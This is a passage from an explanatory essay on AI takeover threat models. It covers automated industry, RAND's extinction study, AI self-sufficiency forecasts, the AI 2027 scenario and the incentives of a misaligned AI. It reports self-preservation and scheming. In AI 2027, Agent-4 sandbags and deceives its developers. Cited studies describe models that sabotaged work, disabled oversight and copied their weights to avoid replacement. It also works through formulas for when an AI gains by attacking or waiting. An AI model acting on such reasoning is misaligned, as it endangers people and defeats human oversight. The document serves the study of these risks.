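| What doubles | Doubling time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated industry with American methods of 2017 | about 1 year | Binder |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | well under 2 years | Binder |
| The same, reinvesting only half of its output | 20 months | Binder |
| Electricity supply, starting from today's economy | about 4 years, then 2 more | Binder |
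| Industry growing as fast as people now build factories and robots | a few years to months | Forethought |
| Peak growth rate, judging by how fast living things reproduce | possibly days or weeks | Forethought |

Binder's estimate relies on existing production methods, without new science or superintelligence. The robots can be conventional too. Ordinary industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, but they lacked the intelligence to see and adapt. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

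Doubling the automated part of the economy every year matters only once that part is large enough. If it starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest, it takes ten years to catch up, and if it starts at an eighth, it takes three. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double, with robot production rising from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Some jobs may also be hard to automate. If people still have to do one task in 20, Binder estimates that production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks can do the remaining one.

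The estimate is more convincing about what industry could do than about what it will do, because its tables leave out planning laws, local opposition and shortages of particular machines. Binder replies that the profits would be so large that some country would allow the robots, and its rivals would then feel pressure to follow. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without faster research. Automating research alone might not, which suggests that factories limit economic growth more than ideas do.

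Davidson's scenario, in which one company outgrows the rest of the world, probably requires faster growth than Binder's yearly doubling if the company's followers are only months behind. New technology would have to cut the doubling time to about a month. Forethought's comparison with living things suggests that physics might allow this, but bacteria and insects can reproduce without building chip factories. In Binder's model, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the production of its followers, which would matter a great deal in a war between otherwise equal sides but would not by itself be enough to overwhelm the world.

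An AI that meant to take over would not have to build any of this in secret, because companies and governments would have their own strong reasons to build automated factories and let AI run them. Binder expects military power to depend more and more on such factories. People would then have several years to see the robots arriving and decide who or what should control them.

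## Could an AI with a decisive lead kill everyone and keep itself running?

An AI could become able to overpower humanity several years before it could keep itself running without people. To cause extinction, it would have to reach every group of survivors, and to outlive them, it would need an economy that works without people.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

People who give a probability of "doom" from AI often mean different things by it. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Elon Musk's estimate of about 20% and the 10–25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may therefore refer to different events. Hinton's estimate is 10–20%, but he says anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

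*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. People may survive an irreversible collapse but can never restore a viable civilisation. Under permanent disempowerment, they might even live in material comfort. Even an enormous number of deaths need not lead to any of these three outcomes if enough people and knowledge survive.

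They argue that the case for extinction has to be made separately from the case for disaster. For humanity to die out, harm has to spread across the world, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors have to fail to adapt and recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next. An AI that can shut down power grids could cause a disaster, but that is little reason to think that a fishing village without a grid would die out.

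Preparations for survival could therefore save people even after every attempt to control the AI has failed. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control and recovery, so a single attack could disable both. Recovery is also much harder if the AI is still running, because it can keep looking for survivors who could have come out of hiding once a natural plague ended.

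Disempowerment could also happen gradually, if governments and companies handed over more and more decisions to AI systems until people could no longer take them back. Delegation doesn't have this result as long as people can still overrule or replace the systems.

### RAND's search for a scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study, examines whether an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't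 count societal collapse as success.

The difficulty is in the last fraction of a per cent. The number of survivors is the population multiplied by the share who live through the attack, so with about 8.2 billion people in the world:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99996% | about 3,000 |

Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Many survivors would be in remote places or would have isolated themselves once they heard what was happening, so whatever killed the others would be less likely to reach them.

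The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war, though such a war would be a catastrophe without precedent. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not hit everyone directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

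The team could not rule out human extinction from pathogens. It thought someone could probably design a biological attack with nearly 100% lethality, and that an AI could help spread it quickly worldwide. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves. An AI would have to find and kill them after the pandemic had killed the people who keep its infrastructure running.

The study found that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move to wherever remained habitable, including the poles. But industry can also make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's description of this as "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".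 The team added that it was unclear what an AI would contribute, since the hard part is running an enormous industrial programme and hiding it from international monitoring.

An attacker could also combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. A catastrophe that left enough survivors for a viable population might still lead to extinction later, because a small, scattered population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

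The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and says it isn't absurd to think AI could kill everyone. But he opposes halting AI development, because people would give up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger.

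The study makes a strong case that human extinction would be difficult to cause and would not result from a single accident. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. Its hypothesis is hard to refute because, with the word "conclusively" in it, a plausible but uncertain scenario doesn't contradict it. The three routes are also dangers that people already understand, and a far more capable attacker might find others.

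### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) raises a more damaging objection, that an AI could take control of the world before it tried to kill everyone. Those who seize power seldom begin by killing everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, if it wanted to.

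The example of Rotterdam favors the argument. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would need an equivalent, either robots or obedient people. Other countries have fought on through far heavier losses. But the basic point is sound, and it changes what RAND's findings imply.

Most of the obstacles that RAND identified exist because people are still in charge and would resist. An AI that governed the world would not have to hide a chemical plant from inspectors, and it could search for isolated communities for decades. The reply offers no concrete method of killing everyone that RAND had overlooked, as one commenter complained, but the argument doesn't need a new method, because control of the world would make the known ones much easier.

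Control would also weaken RAND's requirement that the AI intend extinction. The RAND team reasoned that nobody could heat the planet to a lethal degree unintentionally, because doing so would take deliberate concealment. An AI in control would not need to conceal the warming, since nobody would be able to object. It might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of expanding its industry. Sienicki and Sienicki's main thesis is similar: an AI could cause this kind of catastrophe without being hostile or intending harm.

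Even an AI that seized control before killing everyone would still need something to keep its machines running afterwards, whether it killed people quickly or slowly.

### The work that AI would have to take over

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) tests for self-sufficiency by asking whether AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She proposed this test because people keep arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" already exists, whereas nobody thinks today's AI would survive without us.

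To avoid a shutdown, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power stations and the grid, repair the buildings that house the chips, and replace whatever wore out. At first the AIs could increase their numbers by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. To grow beyond that they would need new hardware, which today means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and building data centres and power plants for them.

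Each of these steps depends on others that have nothing to do with AI. A mine needs vehicles, the vehicles need tyres and fuel, and someone has to deliver all of it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Cotra and Lee, the editor and moderator Clara Collier asks how anyone could separate the AI supply chain from the rest of the economy. Cotra replies that specialised machines will not cover the thousands of small tasks, so self-sufficiency probably requires general-purpose robots that can learn whatever job comes up.

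Over longer periods the AIs would also have to find substitutes when materials ran out, cope with pollution from their own factories, and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks doing all this would eventually require science well beyond what people know now.

The definition depends on what AI is already doing as well as what it could do. A highly capable AI is not self-sufficient if people still repair the power lines, because it would have to build repair robots quickly after those people died. Cotra expects a short delay between AI becoming able to do such work and doing it. Companies that make AI, chips and chip-making equipment have strong commercial reasons to automate, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

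### Research comes before production

An AI that does all AI research can still depend entirely on people for its electricity. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates AI research from AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She then sets three levels of automation for each, based on what would happen if either the humans or the AIs were removed:

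| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without humans, the AIs still make some progress, however slowly |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would do more damage than losing all the humans |
| Supremacy | Output would rise if the humans left |

Farming has not reached adequacy even after centuries of mechanisation, because tractors and harvesters still need people to operate them. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner no longer improves a chess program's play.

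Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year, at around 2031. Adequacy in production is roughly what she means by barely self-sufficient AI. In January 2026 she thought this might arrive within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Under her forecasts, there could be up to about five years in which AI no longer needs people to improve itself but still needs them to keep it running.

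Another forecast implies a similar interval. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of a post by Redwood Research, gives a median of early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity across the AI supply chain and in armed conflict. The medians are more than three and a half years apart, but the real delay could be shorter, because if research parity comes late, there may also be many more robots by then. Both forecasts predate METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, which is a reason to expect the research milestones sooner, but less of a reason to expect robots sooner.

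An AI that had reached supremacy in production would far exceed the minimum needed to keep itself running. Cotra thinks that by then countries would rely entirely on automated militaries, and that AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to.

### Ten years or fifty?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI is much too early. He gives less than a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never does. His median is 50 years.

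Lee's main evidence is how slowly working robots spread. Six years before the discussion, he saw small robots delivering lunches on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, and the company behind them has grown a lot, but they are still uncommon. Waymo's cars already drive themselves, but building enough of them will take years. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage, and their hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years.

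Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which aren't very useful yet. If better AI made them useful, production could grow quickly. Lee accepts that production is fairly predictable once it takes off, but says a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week can't replace a person, however good its software is.

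Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know the right settings for particular machines and the problems that the wrong ones cause. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, since automating chip factories would be very profitable. She also expects future AI to work out the rest by trial and error, though it would do so badly at first.

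Lee's evidence is strongest for a world in which people design the robots and pay for each one out of the profits it makes. It applies less to a world with superintelligence, which a decisive lead would normally involve. Cotra thinks such an AI might skip humanoid robots and develop small self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but thinks it might still take decades. Their disagreement is therefore about how much intelligence can shorten slow experiments.

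### When dependence protects people

An AI that depends on human labour has a selfish reason to spare the people who maintain it. This dependence also limits what an AI can do, whatever its goals, because an AI that loses power halfway through an attack can't finish it. These two protections fail in different circumstances.

An AI that is indifferent to its own survival has no reason to spare the people who keep the power stations running. But it would still need power to reach the last survivors, so RAND's fourth requirement applies to it as well. It could kill billions of people and then lose power while some remained alive. Its need for power would not protect humanity if the damage continued without the AI, as extreme heating of the planet would, or if the survivors were too few and too scattered to recover.

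An AI might also keep some workers and kill everyone else. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. That is less than about 1% of humanity, so even AI's present dependence on people would directly protect only a small minority. But an AI could not count on keeping exactly the people it needed, because the workers need farmers, doctors and a functioning society around them, and might refuse to work after seeing most of humanity die.

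The number of people needed will fall as automation spreads. If it is 30 million now, automating 99% of the work would reduce it to 300,000, and automating 99.99% would reduce it to 3,000. Cotra describes later stages in which people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces and carry out physical tasks as an AI instructs them. At that point, a few thousand prisoners or willing collaborators could be enough.

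Lee doubts that the number could fall so far before robots can do everything. A robot may do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be at that mine for the remaining 1%, and the same is true of forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. He thinks an AI-directed society would still need tens of millions of people, though he expects such a society to be possible a decade or more before AI can do without people entirely. Both he and Cotra are only guessing so far, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

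The AI might also not need a complete economy when it attacks. If it already had some robots, working power stations and a stock of spare parts, it would only have to build the rest before the existing equipment wore out. That would let it attack sooner, but at greater risk to itself. If it had overlooked some piece of human knowledge, it might discover the mistake only when a factory failed to restart and no humans were left to explain why. A careful AI would therefore wait until it had a large margin for error, but a careless one might attack too early and destroy itself as well as humanity.

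### The wait in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes what a careful AI might do. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan interviews one of its lead authors about the sequence of events, and Manuel reposted the first half on the EA Forum. The scenario has two endings. In the one its authors thought more likely, an American company called OpenBrain keeps racing against China despite signs that its AI has its own goals.

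| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI does the work of the best human coder, faster and cheaply |
| August 2027 | AI does the same for all the cognitive work in AI research |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year of progress in algorithms every week |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task |
| 2028 | The United States and China strike a deal over their AIs, and robot production takes off |
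| 2029 | Robots and factories continue to multiply |
| 2030 | The AI kills all or nearly all humans with a biological weapon |

Agent-4 stays inside the company instead of trying to escape. Lifland explains that a runaway copy would have few chips, because the leading companies own most of them, and that the AIs still inside would soon outpace it. If people noticed the escape, they would also unite against the copy. By staying, Agent-4 can use the company's computers and influence the people who run it. It secretly holds back some of its abilities to gain time, and designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

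The company then relies on its AI for more and more strategic decisions because the AI is better at making them, and the government starts to do the same. China has a misaligned AI too. The two governments agree to build new chips that can run only an AI with the combined goals of both systems, believing that this will end the arms race. Meanwhile, both countries set up special zones where robots can build factories and more robots with little interference. People still formally approve some decisions, but they have little power.

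The AI meets three of RAND's four requirements by 2030. It can deceive people by 2027, gains control of physical systems over the next two years, and can survive alone by 2030. The fourth requirement is the goal of causing extinction, which the AI never has as a basic goal. Agent-4's drives are to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. AI 2027 compares its concern for people's preferences to most people's concern for the preferences of insects.

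Filan asks why a superintelligence would take two years to act. Lifland says he and his co-authors had no strong view about the exact length. In the scenario, humanity's last real chance to stop the AI passes around the end of 2027, so the AI loses very little by waiting, and it wants to be extremely confident that its robot economy will work without people. He admits it is slightly odd that the AI is sure of its control over humanity but not yet of its own supplies. He also rejects the suggestion that the AI would hurry because distant galaxies are drifting out of reach, since it would lose only a tiny share of the available resources.

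The two-year build-up is one of the more doubtful parts of the scenario. It is faster than Binder's estimate for automated industry with existing methods would suggest, and Lee would expect it to take decades. But a slower build-up would only postpone people's deaths, because they lose control before it begins. Filan points out that for most of 2028 and 2029, life seems basically fine for humans in many ways.

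The delay could be a real opportunity if the AI's control were less complete. Lifland now expects several companies to be close together during a takeoff, with none clearly ahead, and their AIs might be able to monitor one another. The scenario was meant as a detailed illustration, and its authors never thought that every particular was likely. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals they chose for the AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence has also moved, from 2028 when the scenario came out to about 2030 by the time of the interview.

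### Would it kill people at all?

Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, though he says many of those who wrote the scenario were close to 50% at the time. His main reason is that a superintelligence would sacrifice very little by keeping people alive. For example, it could move them all to Antarctica, which would only slightly slow its industrial expansion.

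The AI would need some reason to spare humanity, even though doing so would require only a small sacrifice. Lifland suggests that it might care about people very slightly, which could be enough. He also mentions *acausal trade*, a speculative kind of bargain between parties that can't communicate, in which each does what the other would want because it expects the other to reason in the same way. An AI might spare humanity in the hope of such a bargain with distant aliens who care about humans. However, people could be a nuisance or a small risk to the AI, and Lifland can imagine an AI killing them but keeping scans of their brains.

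It is only partly reassuring that an AI could spare people using few resources. If killing them would also take few, the outcome depends on minor features of the AI's goals that nobody can now predict. In the comparison with insects, people rarely set out to exterminate a species of beetle, but they don't reroute a motorway to save one either. Lifland's estimate is a considered opinion about motives and isn't based on experiments.

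Filan raises another possible reason for restraint, which he attributes to an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. If many AIs with different goals traded with one another, they would need something like property rights. An AI that killed obsolete humans and took their possessions would set a precedent, and more advanced AIs might later do the same to it. Each generation would then have a reason to protect the one before it. Lifland replies that intelligence has limits, so an AI that had reached them would have no smarter successor to fear. Filan thinks reaching those limits might take ages, in which case people would be safe for a long time, though not in control.

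## When would an AI with a lead choose to attack?

An AI with a lead would attack if it expected to get more of what it wanted by trying to take over than by carrying on peacefully. While the lead is small, the choice depends on exactly what the AI wants and what people offer it. Once the lead is overwhelming, almost any goal that conflicts with human goals could be enough to make it attack.

### What a takeover attempt requires

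The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the requirements for a rational takeover attempt into agency, goals and incentives.

Agency means that the AI can make plans, that its plans determine what it does, and that it sticks to them long enough to carry them out. The AI must also think of taking over as a way to get what it wants. A person going out for coffee, for example, doesn't consider seizing the government to secure it.

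An AI would choose to attack only if its goals concern what happens in the world and reach far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and be useful. An AI that wants coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes two years. Developers will probably give AIs most of these traits on purpose, because customers want assistants that can run a project for months and deliver a result. But Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic argument. Training an AI to make money over the next year might make it care about that year, but it's unclear why it would also care about the next million years.

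An AI that meets all these requirements still needs an incentive, meaning that it prefers its best takeover plan to its best peaceful alternative. Whether it does depends on how much it would gain by winning, how likely it is to win, how bad losing would be, and how much it dislikes what it would have to do to win, such as lying or killing.

### What odds would be good enough?

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and peaceful cooperation is worth *c*. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *p* on average, so it pays when

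*p* > *c*.

Suppose cooperating has a value *c* of 0.3. An AI with a 5% chance of success expects 0.05 from attacking, so it cooperates. With a 90% chance, it expects 0.9, so it attacks. Its goals are the same in both cases, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how the same system would behave with a much larger lead.

The classic argument doesn't need this comparison because it assumes that *p* is close to 1. Carlsmith illustrates this with Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to keep checking that it has succeeded. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, *c* is 0.999, and a takeover makes sense only if the risk of failure is below 0.1%, so a 1% chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip would deter it.

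A large capability gap also gives the AI more ways to take over. A strong aversion to lying will stop an AI that can take over only by lying, but an AI with hundreds of other ways can probably find one that its aversions don't cover.

The calculation assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. An overconfident AI might attack when its real chance of success is only 5%.

### Waiting, or acting before a successor arrives

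Time changes the calculation because the odds may improve. Let *p*₁ be the chance of success now, *p*₂ the chance in a year, and *q* the chance that the AI will still be in a position to act by then. Leaving aside what it gains from cooperating in the meantime, waiting is better when

*q* × *p*₂ > *p*₁.

If the chance of success will rise from 5% to 90%, waiting is better as long as *q* is above about 6%. An AI whose lead is growing should therefore wait even if it thinks people will probably discover or replace it. An AI that can't yet run without human labour has another reason to wait.

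An AI that is sure to lose its position can have reason to attack even when its chance of success is low. Suppose a company is about to replace its system with a successor that has other goals. If the old system sees no value in anything the successor will do, both *q* and *c* are zero, and attacking with a 5% chance of success is better than not attacking. In Filan's interview, Lifland describes this as perhaps the strongest case for an AI to escape from its company early. If the successor would achieve a tenth of what the old system wants, however, *c* is 0.1 and a 5% chance is too low.

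Much therefore depends on whether an AI can pass its goals on to its successor. If people find it hard to give an AI the goals they intend, the AI might find it just as hard with its successor. Lifland replies that the AI in *AI 2027* puts perhaps 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could. It might also be easier to pass on goals that a system already has than to instil different ones. Both points are plausible, but nobody has tested them on such a system. If Lifland is wrong, each generation of AI faces as much risk from the next as people do, and in a fast takeoff the next generation may be only weeks away.

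Some evidence suggests that current methods can produce AI that resists replacement. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable their oversight, and copied what they believed were their own weights to another server. The tests were staged, and the models had no real prospect of escaping. They show that a model can act this way, but not that it first considers whether it is likely to succeed.

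Early attempts on poor odds could even help people, by giving them a warning that they would not get from a patient AI. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, expect that a failed takeover would unite people against sharing the world with such systems.

### Giving AI something to lose

If an attack is worthwhile only when *p* is larger than *c*, people can make it less attractive by raising *c*. Salib and Goldstein propose raising it by giving AI systems legal rights.

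They begin with the present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has good reason to delete or retrain the first, and the courts and police would support it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to disable people first, and people who foresee that have a reason to act before the AI does. In Salib and Goldstein's model, "attacking" means trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other side:

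| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI gets more by attacking whether people attack (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). The same is true for people, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

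Humans and an AI can't rule out an attack by signing a peace treaty, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be shut down wouldn't be credible on its own either, because people would gain by withdrawing it later. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest giving AIs rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could sell a vaccine design in return for computing time, then sell another. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. In the model, every exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 of them each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

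The evidence cited that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in either case could cheaply replace everything the other offered.

The model also favours trade in two ways. First, it leaves out the possibility that trade might end or that the AI might care less about distant gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange has more than a 0.06% chance of being the last, the expected total from trade never reaches 5,000, however long the sides are willing to trade. Second, the model assumes that an attacker forfeits everything it has earned from trade, whereas a real AI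 could trade for years, keep the proceeds and attack once its odds had improved.

To reduce this second danger, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, with penalties based on how much a violation helped the AI gain power. People could also prepare a system that would destroy advanced chip factories after an AI attack, or an off switch that works only some of the time. A switch that stops three attacks in ten would reduce a 90% chance of success to 63%.

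Even if trade is worth more than conquest, both sides need some trust. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI and the other payoffs stay the same. The AI then does better by trading only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that people won't attack.

Salib and Goldstein accept that granting rights to AI systems would make no difference if the systems were too weak to threaten anyone or so strong that they would lose nothing in a war. They expect the stage in between to last a fairly long time. In a takeoff lasting months, however, that stage could end before a legislature passed a law granting those rights.

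Private deals might be quicker. A company could promise an AI computing time for its own purposes if it admits that its goals differ from the company's. How much the company would have to offer depends on the AI's chance of taking everything and on how quickly extra resources lose value to it. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, a 1% share is worth 1% as much as having everything, so it would prefer even a 5% chance of getting everything. If the value grows only with the square root of the share, 1% is worth 10% as much as everything, and the AI would accept the deal. But it would also have to believe the promise, which the company could break without penalty under present law.

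### Why a bargain might not last

War wastes resources, so both sides should be able to find a division they prefer to fighting. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this standard model of bargaining to AI and looks for reasons why a bargain might fail. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources, an example Salib and Goldstein use with even odds, the possible bargains look like this:

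| AI's chance of winning | What the AI expects from war | What people expect from war | Share people could keep in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 79% | 1% | 1–21% |

A bargain is possible in every row, even when the AI is almost certain to win. But people can keep at most what they would expect to have after a war, plus the 20% of resources that the war would destroy. If a better weapon reduced the destruction to a thousandth of all resources, people facing certain defeat could bargain for at most that thousandth.

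Goldstein thinks such bargains are especially likely to fail between people and AI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each demands at least 56% of the resources, for a total of at least 112%.

Another difficulty is that the balance of power keeps changing. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and the odds are even today but the AI will have a 90% chance of winning next year. People can expect 40% of the original total by fighting now, but at most 28% from a bargain next year. The AI can promise not to renegotiate, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. So a fast takeoff gives the AI a reason to wait and people a reason to strike early, and the AI can foresee that people may do so.

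Enemies have sometimes limited their wars by agreeing to spare cities or respect a border. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so there may be no obvious limits for both sides to observe. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast they increase, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. The cap addresses the shift in power most directly, but people in a race may not have enough control over progress to impose it.

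### What could people sell to a superintelligence?

Trade can survive even if an AI is better than people at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would give up $500 of paid work to do it, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to discover as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the maintenance better itself.

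An AI can copy itself, so it is probably short of chips or energy rather than time. If it is short of chips, it gains by leaving maintenance to people, who don't run on chips. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would want to seize the power supply and leave people to starve, but they hope that a very capable AI would solve the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

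Comparative advantage means that people could do some work for the AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would cover the cost of supporting them. Horses could still do farm work after tractors arrived, but less and less of it was worth their feed. The argument from comparative advantage also assumes that neither side can seize the other's property. An AI with a decisive lead could take everything people own, so trade protects people only if dealing with them is easier than removing them.

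For example, suppose people's work provides an AI with 5 units of resources a year, but they occupy land and use energy that would provide it with 8. The AI would then gain 3 units a year by removing them. If removing them would take 100 units, the AI would need more than 30 years to recover those resources, and it may never bother. If its lead has reduced the requirement to 1 unit, it would need only four months. A growing capability gap reduces the resources needed to remove people, and may also make their land more valuable to the AI.

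Humans don't trade with ants, and people who expect the worst often cite this as a reason to think an AI wouldn't trade with us. Grace (2023) thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, a problem an AI wouldn't have with us. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects and repairing cracks. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would accept about $5 a day in sugar and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, which is probably cheaper than a human cleaner.

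Even creatures without useful skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants could understand that they would get honey in the garden for leaving the house, both they and the homeowner would be spared trouble. An AI might likewise find it easier to ask people to move than to fight them.

Grace's argument is a good reply to the claim that a stronger party never has any use for a weaker one. But she concedes that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, which would leave us less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. Even when trade is possible, the stronger party might still choose to attack. Someone who could offer ants honey to leave the house might poison them instead if that were easier and more reliable.

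### Killing without hostility, and reasons for mercy

An AI could kill people without hating them, because its expanding industry could make the Earth uninhabitable. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that people would die in such an expansion if keeping them alive required more sacrifice than the AI was motivated to make. The post describes an active wish to kill people as a less important danger, though not a negligible one.

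The AI might also attack to prevent future threats. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on LessWrong, asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear. People might be no match for the AI themselves, but they would already have built one superintelligence and could build another with different goals. Killing everyone would permanently remove that possibility. MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

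The best reply is Lifland's point that the AI would give up very little by sparing people. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. If the AI cared about human survival even a billionth as much as about everything else, it would let people live. That much concern is plausible in a system that learned from human writing, since most people wouldn't destroy an inhabited planet to become very slightly richer. The AI also wouldn't need to kill people to prevent a rival, because an AI strong enough to kill everyone could probably take away their chips and watch them instead. Even so, the commenter puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%.

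However, an AI that cared slightly about humans might still not spare us. It could care slightly about many things, and using the Earth for something else might serve some of them better. An AI that liked having minds around, for example, might prefer to replace us with minds it liked more. The month's delay would also be a greater loss for an AI with rivals. If ten years of progress happened in one year, a competitor could increase its effective compute sevenfold in that month.

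In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die merely as a side effect of industrial growth. He expects them to fight back unless the AI disempowered them almost instantly, so he thinks a takeover would probably cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. This argument is persuasive if people can see what is happening and still control weapons, but less so if they have already handed the weapons over.

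People who can still damage data centres or launch missiles are a real threat to the AI, so it has more to lose by sparing them. Once they can't do those things, it loses very little by sparing them. A very large capability gap would therefore make an attack more likely to benefit the AI, but it would also give the AI less need to kill.

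## Would a slow takeoff remove the danger?

A slow takeoff would make a sudden attack less likely to succeed, but it would not remove the danger. If each AI system is only slightly better than the last, people can find faults while the systems are weak, and no new system is far ahead of those already in use. But even a small improvement can be enough to make AI capable of defeating humanity, and people could also lose control gradually without any AI attacking them.

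### The case for small steps

The classic takeover story depends on a wide capability gap between the newest AI and everything that might stop it. Some optimists reply that developers can avoid such a gap by training a slightly better system, testing it and putting it to work before they train the next one. Each new system is then deployed among many AIs that are nearly as capable, which can monitor it, check its work and fix the weaknesses it might exploit.

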